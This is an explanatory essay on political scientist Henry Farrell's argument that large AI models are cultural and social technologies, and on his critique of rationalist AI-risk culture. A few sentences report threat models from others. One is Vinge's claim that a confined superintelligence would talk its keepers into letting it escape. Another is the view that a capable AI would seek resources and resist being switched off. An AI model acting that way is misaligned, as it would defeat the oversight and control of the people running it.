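# Henry Farrell on large AI models as cultural technologies and on rationalist AI-risk culture

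## Who Henry Farrell is and where his view of AI comes from, to mid-2023

Henry Farrell is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how democracies, markets and states use information. Since 2023 he has written increasingly about artificial intelligence. He argues that large AI models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, images or other human-made data, have more in common with print, markets and bureaucracies than with minds. He also argues that much talk of superintelligence comes from science fiction and one intellectual movement around Silicon Valley. He had mostly developed the first argument by the summer of 2023, drawing largely on other people's ideas.

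Farrell is a professor of international affairs at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to his *About & CV* page. He co-founded Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics, and from 2019 to 2022 he edited The Monkey Cage, a political science blog at the Washington Post. He also writes Programmable Mutter, which the magazine Inside Story lists as his Substack newsletter. International relations scholars know him best for his research with Abraham Newman on economic coercion, which traces how the United States came to use the world's financial and information networks to pressure other countries.

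The AI debate he entered has its own vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of mental tasks. The Singularity is a predicted moment when machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves and ordinary human history ends. The novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 essay. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Rationalism here means the movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members want to reason better and keep AI from destroying humanity.

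### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. The network is in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in passages of human writing, by having it assign a probability to every word that could come next. A program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. The program shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words. The trained network can continue almost any text plausibly.

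Such a network is as likely to continue a question with more questions as with an answer, so developers add human feedback. People compare answers and mark the better one. Developers typically train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the network until its answers score well.

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check has become a central further step in training. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a program that must pass a set of tests. Software marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This step rewards answers that work, whereas prediction and human feedback reward resemblance to what people wrote or liked. Neither Farrell nor the researchers he drew on had this step in mind in 2023.

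### Simon, Hayek and Scott

Farrell came to language models from the study of institutions, and from that field's old problem of how a society of millions can act on knowledge that no one person could hold.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who was also a founder of AI research, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people cannot survey all their options and work out the consequences of each, so they settle for a choice that is good enough. Organisations partly make up for these limits by splitting large problems into small ones, fixing routines, and filtering the information each official receives, so that the official decides only a narrow question on a few facts. Simon later added that attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. On this view, bureaucracies are tools for thinking that people relied on long before computers.

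Friedrich Hayek made a parallel case for markets in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, using the example of tin. If a mine fails somewhere in the world, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, there is less tin for everyone else and its price rises. Manufacturers respond by using less tin or switching to a substitute. That raises demand for the substitute, so its price rises too, and its users also start to economise. The adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone involved knows, or needs to know, what happened to the tin. A single price stands in for many local facts, which Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", but nearly all of those facts are lost. Nobody can tell from the price alone whether a mine failed or somebody found a new use for tin.

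James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist with anarchist sympathies, examined the harm such simplification can do. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he described how governments imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers so that they could tax and conscript people whose local arrangements they had not understood. In German scientific forestry, one of his cases, officials reduced the forest to a figure for saleable timber, then replanted forests to suit that figure, in even rows of a single species. The first crop did well, but later ones declined because the figure left out the undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil alive.

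Farrell calls markets and bureaucracies social technologies, meaning arrangements that coordinate many people by processing information about them. He draws on Hayek to explain why they are useful and on Scott to explain the damage they do, and he attributes both to the way they compress information.

### Gopnik's cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, gave Farrell a way to include language models in this group. In a July 2022 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), she described them as cultural technologies, which pass on and reorganise what other people have learned, as writing, print and library catalogues do. She wrote that intelligence and agency are "the wrong categories" for such systems, and compared asking whether GPT-3 (a 2020 OpenAI model) is intelligent to asking whether the University of California's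 library is.

Gopnik's column for the Association for Psychological Science that autumn, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, adds the contrast between imitation and innovation that drives her research. A four-year-old on the Berkeley campus, puzzled by a clock high on a tower, decided that somebody had put it there so that children could not reach it and break it. Given the same question, GPT-3 produced the answer that the clock is there to tell the time. Gopnik argues that culture advances through a balance of imitation and innovation, and that language models supply only imitation. She also makes a point closer to Farrell's own field, that print spread libel as well as Benjamin Franklin's pamphlets, and that the results were tolerable because people also invented editors, libel laws and librarians.

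Gopnik and two colleagues at Berkeley tested the contrast and released a preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, in May 2023. In October, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik 2023) gave the full set of scores, adding figures for each model. Participants had to reach a goal without the usual tool, for instance to draw a circle without a compass. They chose among an object that people associate with the tool but that does not help (a ruler), an unrelated object that would work (a teapot with a round bottom), and an irrelevant one (a stove). In a separate imitation task, they saw the same objects and picked the one that "goes best" with the compass, where the expected answer was the ruler. Forty-two children aged three to seven and 30 adults took part. The models received each question as text six times, once for each order of the three options.

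| | Imitation: picks the associated object | Innovation: picks the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choice would score about 33%, so the lowest score, 8.9%, shows a real pull towards the wrong object. That fits a system that follows associations in text. But GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, which is less than twice the standard error of that gap, based on the published figures, and so short of the usual threshold for a real difference. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, and nobody concluded from this that children cannot innovate.

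The three psychologists, at University College London, wrote 20 new problems of the same type, with four options each, and gave them to 100 adults and to newer models. When GPT-4o had to name only an object, it scored 12 to 14 points below the adults. When the prompt had it assess each object first, it scored 85%, compared with about 86% for people. In a second experiment with a larger sample, GPT-4o scored 86.0% and people scored 88.2%. GPT-4o was also better than GPT-3.5 at finding unusual uses for objects. It chose a wig to sweep a floor every time, while GPT-3.5 never did. It still failed on some problems, such as choosing a ruler to cut a cucumber into cubes, which 80% of people solved. With nine options, its score fell to 71%, compared with 79% for people. Gjerde and colleagues did not test children.

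Harder versions have since appeared. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents 14,000 household problems in which a model must name both the right object and the part of it that does the job. GPT-5.2 found the object 52% of the time, and both the object and the part 18% of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, scored 62% and 26%. But GPT-5.2 generated the objects and tasks, and a language model judged which solution was best, so a "wrong" answer may sometimes be reasonable. The main results also compare models only with each other. The 2023 experiment now looks weak as evidence of a fixed limit on language models, because a 2024 model already matched adults on simple choices among objects.

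In another test by Gopnik's group, four-year-olds experimented with a machine that lights up when certain blocks sit on it, and worked out the rule. Language models given a written record of what the children had seen failed to find the rule. Later results are more mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which language-model agents reliably found rules where any one of several blocks is enough, but missed rules that need a combination of blocks. Adults in older studies made the same mistake. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports that adults do well on combinations once they can run their own tests.

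Yiu and colleagues explain the scores by arguing that training a language model does not aim at truth about the outside world, whereas perception and experiment do. They allow that systems that learn by acting might come closer. Reinforcement learning is a step in that direction, at least on tasks a computer can check. Yiu and colleagues' argument therefore fits the models of 2023 better than later ones.

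### Shalizi's Singularity

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, had been writing with Farrell since at least 2011. They later wrote the Science paper *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) with Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Shalizi contributed to Farrell's view of AI with a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (November 28, 2010), which Farrell misdates to 2012 in his retelling. Shalizi begins the post by saying that the Singularity has already happened, that it was the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

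Shalizi checks off the features that people expect of the Singularity: technology that grows too fast to forecast, a disorienting change in how people live and think, and the fusion of humans and machines. The one that mattered most to Farrell is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", by which Shalizi means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private. Shalizi says these systems have a "drive" to expand, because "purpose" would make them sound too human. They calculate constantly and are not intelligent in any way that people would recognise. Farrell responded on his blog within days, and Shalizi discussed that post in *These seeming anchorages are themselves but floating seaweed* (2010).

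The checklist leaves out superhuman intelligence, which believers in the Singularity care about most. Vinge (2010), looking back at his forecast, described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and held that this would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi's post gives good reason to think that society has been through something as disruptive as a Singularity, but no reason to think that smarter machines will not arrive.

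### The shoggoth essay

*The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* recounts how a Twitter user called Tetraspace used a drawing of a shoggoth in 2022 to illustrate the idea that human feedback only masks the strangeness of a language model. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H.P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* that were bred as servants and rebelled against their makers. The drawing spread among rationalists and then through the technology industry.

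In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in The Economist on June 21, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accepted the image of AI as a monster, the shoggoth, but gave it a different meaning. In the central passage, which Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* reproduces, they write that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries", and give the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy as examples. They argue that these systems all turn disordered human knowledge into usable simplifications, and do so without regard for the people they harm. They see language models as the newest and smallest of these systems.

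A longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), followed on Crooked Timber. It replaces Hayek's tin with lithium, which battery makers buy without knowing how it is mined, and adds opinion polls as the way a democracy summarises its public. Farrell then answers the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared language models to lossy image files, which discard detail that nobody can recover. Farrell agrees, but adds that prices, official categories and polls are arguably just as lossy, perhaps more so. The comparison is sound on loss of detail but weaker on correction, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading against it, which tends to move the price, while a false sentence from a language model meets no such pressure.

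The practical questions in the two essays are about institutions. Language models might carry some of the knowledge that prices leave out. Officials might use them to summarise a complicated case or apply a regulation to a new one, but a language model leaves no record like the paper file that lets a citizen trace how an office reached its decision. Pollsters might question simulated voters instead of real ones. The Economist essay concludes that people win some freedom by setting the monsters against each other, as when bureaucracy restrains markets and democracy restrains bureaucracy, and that the task is to learn how language models shift that balance.

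The economist Brad DeLong liked the essay but thought it too gloomy. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, he objected that these systems also make people enormously more productive and collectively more intelligent. The reply printed with his post concedes that nobody can do without these systems, and says the essay was meant to move the argument from a quarrel between prophets of doom and enthusiasts to the specific effects of a new way of representing knowledge.

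A reader of Language Log who signed as Seth raised the harder objection that markets and bureaucracies would vanish if humanity did, while the AI that worries the rationalists would go on without us. Shalizi's own summary, *On Shoggothim* (2023), draws a distinction that supports this objection. He writes that the older monsters do not just take in the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". A language model also takes in those products, but it runs on computers. People can strike, vote or refuse to carry out an order, and this constrains every market and state. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison does not settle whether it would also constrain a sufficiently capable AI.

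## The essays on rationalism and AI risk, from November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later Farrell posted *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (2023) on Crooked Timber. He had written about what language models are in his shoggoth essays that summer, and now turned to the beliefs of the people who build them. He was still writing about the subject in August 2026, when he and Dan Wang traced Silicon Valley's ambitions to 1950s science fiction in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026).

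### God and Money at OpenAI

Farrell read Altman's dismissal as "a fight between God and Money". OpenAI's founders had set it up as a non-profit because they feared what human-level AI might do in the wrong hands. Training then became so expensive that the company took a reported $13 billion from Microsoft. Two of the directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to rationalism and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Farrell thought they plausibly represented the founders' original fear. He expected Money to win, and Altman was back in his job within days.

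Farrell compares the AI safety debate with Scientology because he thinks both grew out of genre fiction. L. Ron Hubbard developed Dianetics, Scientology's forerunner, with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell. Farrell also names two differences. Machine learning works, while the E-meters that Scientologists use do not. And Scientology's doctrine brings in money, because believers pay for more counselling, whereas anyone who thinks AI could destroy humanity has a reason not to sell it.

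Later evidence only partly fits the story of God and Money. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, which had already reinstated Altman when it commissioned the review. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner's account, in Fortune (2024), is also about honesty, but it involves a quarrel over safety. She had co-written a paper that rated the approach of Anthropic, a rival company, above OpenAI's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Distrust of Altman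 and worry about safety were probably hard to separate. In 2025, Farrell wrote that the directors fired Altman for a reported lack of candour.

Farrell is rude about rationalists in the 2023 essay, but he qualifies his criticism more than the title suggests. He says that most people working on existential risk are probably not full believers in Yudkowsky's system, and that rationalism "asks interesting questions that might have real human importance". He also thinks it is too cynical to call talk of extinction a hustle to distract regulators, because people easily come to believe what suits their interests. He would like AI to slow down, but he doubts that the rationalists' reasons for slowing it would lead to good solutions for the problems it actually causes.

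### From Vinge to two rival faiths

Farrell's genealogy begins with a cliché that the critic Dave Langford complained about in 1987: somebody switches on the ultimate computer, asks it the ultimate question, and is told that there is now a God. Vinge gave the idea a more serious form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He argued that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than any human's. That intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors, and humans would no longer be able to predict events. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

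Vinge's essay supports a fearful reading. He thought human extinction possible and argued that two obvious safeguards, confining the machine and building rules into it, would fail. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that led to its escape. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. But he also described a hopeful future of near-immortality in which people become their own successors. One route to it was what he called intelligence amplification, joining people more closely to computers and networks.

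Farrell described what followed in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), which The Economist first published that December. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was hopeful about the Singularity, which he predicted for 2045, but Yudkowsky feared it. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist movement and spread his ideas partly through a 660,000-word Harry Potter story. Rationalists argued at length about how a superhuman mind would behave. In their most notorious thought experiment, Roko's basilisk, a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible and did not help to create it. Farrell argues that rationalism explains why AI pioneers became so concerned with existential risk, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because they thought OpenAI cared too little about the dangers.

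Effective accelerationism is the rival faith to rationalism. Its followers want AI and markets to advance as fast as possible, call their movement a "meta-religion", and trust in a "technocapital Singularity". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its self-declared founder among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto, which also treats efforts to slow AI as a kind of murder. He compares both camps to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who wanted a "Council of Newton" to direct humanity and whose movement broke up into quarrelling sects.

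The division into two camps is neater than Vinge's essay. Farrell writes that, for Vinge, the outcome depended on whether machines enhanced human intelligence or displaced it. Vinge had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer, but he decided that it might create a "sinister elite", and that a mind designed from scratch could be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

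The idea began outside fiction. Vinge quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in the 1950s, and the statistician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that the new machine could do the same. Nine of Vinge's 30 listed sources are works of fiction. Farrell is right that science fiction carried the idea to a generation of engineers, but he overstates its role when he calls the two camps "accidental by-products of science fiction".

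### Minds that people could reason with

In spring 2024, a few weeks after Vinge's death, Farrell looked for something older underlying the two camps. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico held that people can fully understand only what they have made. Franz Kafka's characters, however, struggle inside systems that people made but nobody can understand. Farrell uses the term "Vico's Singularity" for the moment when it became clear that everyone lived under forces that people had made but could not understand. That moment came long before computers, as did the Industrial Revolution, which was the singularity in Shalizi's 2010 version.

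Farrell places the rationalists on Vico's side. They assume that a superhuman AI would reason and have goals, so people could use decision theory and game theory to predict its behaviour. Optimists infer that the right incentives could constrain it, while pessimists infer that it would trap its makers, as in Roko's basilisk. Both groups assume that the world will stay comprehensible. Farrell regards this comforting belief as a superstition, much like a Renaissance magician's belief that he could bargain with spirits. Effective accelerationists draw on the opposite view, that of the philosopher Nick Land, who celebrates capitalism and technology as inhuman forces that will break human understanding apart.

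The charge that rationalists imagine AI as a humanlike mind is only half right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom many of them follow, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. But these thinkers do assume that a very capable AI would pursue some goal consistently, and would therefore seek resources and resist being switched off. Farrell bet that AI systems have no will of their own and would not acquire one soon. As in the shoggoth essays, he proposed that people manage them like markets and bureaucracies, which nobody fully understands either. He admitted that he had no image as powerful as the angels and monsters he wanted to replace.

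### Alchemists and their patrons

In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Lawfare, 2025), a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Farrell turns from Silicon Valley to Washington. He compares AI's prophets to the alchemists who promised Emperor Rudolf II gold and eternal life, and who also had influence with a ruler. Farrell says that a "monocultural community" of rationalists, longtermists and Singularity enthusiasts has largely captured debate about AI. Longtermists hold that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He adds that the AI companies reinforce this capture because they hold most of the data on what the newest models can do.

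Farrell writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China its most advanced chips. His evidence is off-the-record conversations, which readers cannot check. The official justification stressed Chinese military use. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke publicly of AI's "potentially god-like powers", which supports the claim that the expectation existed, but how much it influenced the decision remains uncertain.

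This is also the most generous of the essays. Following Becker, Farrell says the visions are "not inherently stupid", and he thinks the great majority of people who hold them are no more hypocritical than anyone else. He recalls Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped finance early capitalism. He suggests that the dream of godlike machines may similarly have led people to fund models that would otherwise have looked unaffordable.

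### Whether the origin counts against the belief

The essays mix a history of certain beliefs with a judgement that the beliefs are wrong and a complaint that they draw attention away from other problems. Evidence for the history does little to support the judgement or the complaint. A Crooked Timber reader commenting as Z noticed this on the day the Scientology essay appeared, and asked Farrell to explain his attitude to AI risk separately from his attitude to the people who worry about it.

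A belief that originated in science fiction can still be true. But if many engineers took it from the same few novels and websites, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the belief has to be judged on the arguments for it. Farrell says little about those arguments in the essays. His main point is that existing AI is a family of statistical techniques, and that debates about superhuman minds may do little to help us understand them. Vinge and Yudkowsky, however, were writing about systems that did not yet exist.

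Yoshua Bengio is a useful case because he came from outside the movement. He had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind today's models. He began to warn publicly about losing control of AI only in 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT could do. Rationalist arguments had circulated for years by then, so his view was not wholly independent of them. But he knew the "actually existing" technology as well as anybody, and his worry grew as it improved.

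The comparison with religion was common by 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to dismissals of existential risk, cites a Washington Post article of that summer in which critics said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers the comparison in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, published by Noema in 2024. He grants most of the resemblance. Medieval theologians frightened themselves with a God whose power had no limits and whose choices nobody could foresee, and he finds the same structure in fears of an AI that does not share human values. (This sits awkwardly with Farrell's view that rationalists imagine minds they can follow.)

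Moynihan then asks what such a resemblance proves, drawing on a dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was Christian belief about the end of history in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people developed the idea because the promised end never came. In his account, they used it to address questions that religion had left unanswered, and it went wrong mainly when they expected it to answer all of them. Applying this to AI, Moynihan argues that the modern fear of extinction is not simply the old fear of apocalypse renamed, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction leaves a universe without morality. He sees a religious residue in the hope that a well-behaved AGI would permanently settle humanity's disagreements, but he doesn't think any of this shows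 that the risks are unreal.

Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, argues against two harsher critics, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Their acronym groups transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related beliefs into one ideology, which Torres calls a secular religion. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume, for instance, that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that would astonish a medieval peasant, and nobody concludes that they share a religion. Many people accept the argument about AI risk and reject the other beliefs. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their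 philosophy.

This reply is a stronger objection to Torres than to Farrell, who also describes warring camps with shared premises and says that most people in the field are not true believers. It does show that the word "cult" adds little. Brennan also concedes that the discussion needs more "people who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16", which is close to Farrell's own complaint.

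### Ideal reasoners and missing institutions

By 2026 Farrell had a more precise objection, aimed at the rationalists' method. Under Bayes' theorem, a person updates their belief in a claim by multiplying the odds they gave it by how much likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and sees evidence three times likelier if the claim is true should move to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Game theory adds other reasoners, each looking for the strategy that serves them best given what the others will do.

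Farrell and Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that rationalism tries to understand the relation between people and AI entirely as competition among ideal Bayesian agents. They call this "microfoundations all the way up". Microfoundations are the individual behaviour that social scientists use to explain larger patterns. In their view, rationalists have only recently begun to study what happens when many AI systems interact. Farrell and Shalizi would rather start, as Simon did, from people's limits and the institutions that make up for them.

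In *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, an April 2026 essay on a book by the computer scientist Ben Recht, Farrell imagines a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. Optimisation requires an agreed measure of success, but the residents disagree about what that measure should be. More intelligence would not settle the matter, which is why towns hold votes. Recht adds that tests comparing AI with people favour tasks with clear goals and good data, which are the tasks computers can learn to do well. Farrell also criticises people who dismiss AI as hype, because he thinks they slide into denial as others find more uses for it.

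The objection works well against forecasts that AGI will sweep away politics or bureaucracy, but it is less fair as a description of rationalists. In 2014 Scott Alexander, one of their best-known writers, published *Meditations on Moloch*, a long essay on how competition drives societies to sacrifice things that every member values. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled rival teams that neglect safety in a race to build AI, although they used the kind of game theory that Farrell and Shalizi complain of. Even if rationalists have a weak grasp of institutions, the danger of losing control of AI remains, and weak regulators and companies in a race would make it worse.

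### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other problems

In the Economist essay, Farrell calls the quarrel between the two faiths "an attention-sucking black hole". His example is the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where existential risk and AI's promise filled the main programme and other questions were left to a side event called the AI Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology thinker, organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" for subjects such as communities, transparency and power.

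Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, balanced by sex and political ideology. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

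| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of: | Study 1 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2 (1,500 each in the US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
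| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and on most measures they did not make people less worried about present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is consistent with distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply that any fall there was probably smaller than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants in every group of that study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the title makes.

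A post on the rationalist site LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, nevertheless took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what members of the public thought straight after reading five headlines. Farrell's complaint is about summit agendas, research money and officials' time, which are limited. A minister can worry equally about bias and extinction but have room for only one of them on the programme. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects agendas, funding and regulation.

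At that level the evidence is thin on both sides. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into causal steps and questions each one. Investment in AI did rise along with talk of extinction, for example, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both. Governments were also less single-minded than the summit suggests. President Biden's executive order, issued that week, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. The AI law that European Union negotiators agreed on in December 2023 is mostly about present uses such as hiring and policing.

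Farrell has a better case on funding and careers. He cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around the problem of keeping AI from turning against its creators. He infers that even sceptical newcomers look for work where the money and incentives point in one direction, and he calls this his own "jaundiced interpretation". Whether that money came at the expense of research on bias or labour depends on what the donors would otherwise have paid for, which he does not estimate.

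## The 2025 Science paper on large models as cultural and social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in Science in March 2025. It is a four-page policy article without new experiments, and it repeats the charge that talk of superintelligence distracts people. It combines Gopnik's account of cultural technologies with the ideas that Farrell and Shalizi took from Hayek, Simon and Scott, and adds Evans's interest in how AI might help people make discoveries.

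### The argument

Farrell and colleagues argue in roughly these steps:

1. People depend on culture, which passes on what others have learned, and on institutions that coordinate them through lossy summaries. A price, an election result or a figure for gross domestic product condenses what millions of people know and want.
2. Large models condense an enormous body of human writing and images in a similar way. They also let people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.
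3. Intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and set new goals.
4. Large models do none of this. They estimate how probable different sequences of words are, and generate text from the estimates.
5. People should therefore see large models primarily as a new cultural and social technology, and not as agents.

Farrell and colleagues use the example of a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. They say this person is really in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training, rather than talking to an assistant. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025), a blunter companion piece on his blog, Shalizi adds that a programmer who asks a model for code is dealing with the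 people who used to answer questions on Stack Overflow. Researchers with access to the model can measure the relationship using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training document affected a given output.

The comparison with prices and statistics does not show that large models are not agents, since a person's memory of a book is also a lossy summary. The argument against agency depends instead on the claim that models cannot revise their picture of the world or set goals. The paper supports this claim mainly by citing Gopnik's research and by pointing to the falsehoods that models state fluently, which it attributes to their having "no conception of truth and falsity".

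A reader of Farrell's newsletter complained that the paper gives no evidence for its classification and never explains why steam engines fall outside it. Shalizi supplies the missing definition, which is that a specifically cultural technology changes how ideas pass between people, as writing, printing and sound recording do. Steam engines changed society without doing that. Language models plainly fit, but the definition puts no limit on what else they might do.

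### Scaling, AGI and the concession

The paper's boldest claim is that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and scaling will not change this". Scaling means adding data and computing power to current designs. Farrell and colleagues also write that the AGI story "actively distracts from the real problems and opportunities" of these models. They cite no evidence of distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of it among the public in their experiments.

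Farrell and his colleagues concede that artificial agents are possible. Some AI systems, for example in robotics, already try to find out the truth about the world as people do, and they see "no reason, in principle" why one could not succeed, since human brains manage it. In early 2025 they judged all such systems to be far from human abilities. So they agree with people who expect AGI soon that a machine could be an agent, but disagree with them about the route and the timing.

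Taken literally, the scaling claim is only about scaling, so models that developers improve in other ways cannot refute it. By March 2025 AI companies were already using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The paper mentions the resulting "chain of thought" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, only to remark that they "regularly begin from dialogue with their human users". That is true, but it leaves open whether the new training makes them more like agents. The scaling claim therefore applies less to the models of 2026 than readers might suppose.

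### Homogenisation, profit and institutions

Farrell and colleagues prefer to discuss how large models affect culture and power. Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would erase the differences between people, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues see both possibilities in large models. Models are most accurate on what is common in their training data, so they may pull culture towards the average. But they can summarise many perspectives at once. Developers could build groups of models that encode different perspectives and debate each other, or use models to find gaps between fields of expertise that researchers might bridge. This would take deliberate effort, because companies have mostly trained models to repeat routine information helpfully.

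Writers and publishers need each other, but each profits by getting what the other provides cheaply. Digital copying had already sharpened this conflict, as the troubles of local newspapers and academic journals show. Large models process everybody's work at once and belong to a few companies, which may keep the benefits at the expense of the people who supplied the material.

Farrell and his colleagues cite precedents for institutions that could temper the effects of large models. Print gained editors, peer review and libel law, while markets gained deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. These institutions worked unevenly, needed continual revision, and came about only because people inside and outside each trade pressed for them. Similarly, prices leave out the damage from carbon emissions until a state taxes the emissions. Farrell and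 his colleagues do not propose an equivalent for AI. They ask which groups can organise around their interests, and how those groups might shape the technology.

All of these questions would still arise if models had agency. The question of profit would be just as pressing if a company sold highly capable agents that it had trained on other people's work.

### Four ways to think about a cultural technology

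Five months later Farrell returned to the idea in his newsletter post *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* He thought that centring the debate on human culture was still too broad to be much use, so he described four more specific perspectives. He asked when each is useful and deliberately left aside which is right.

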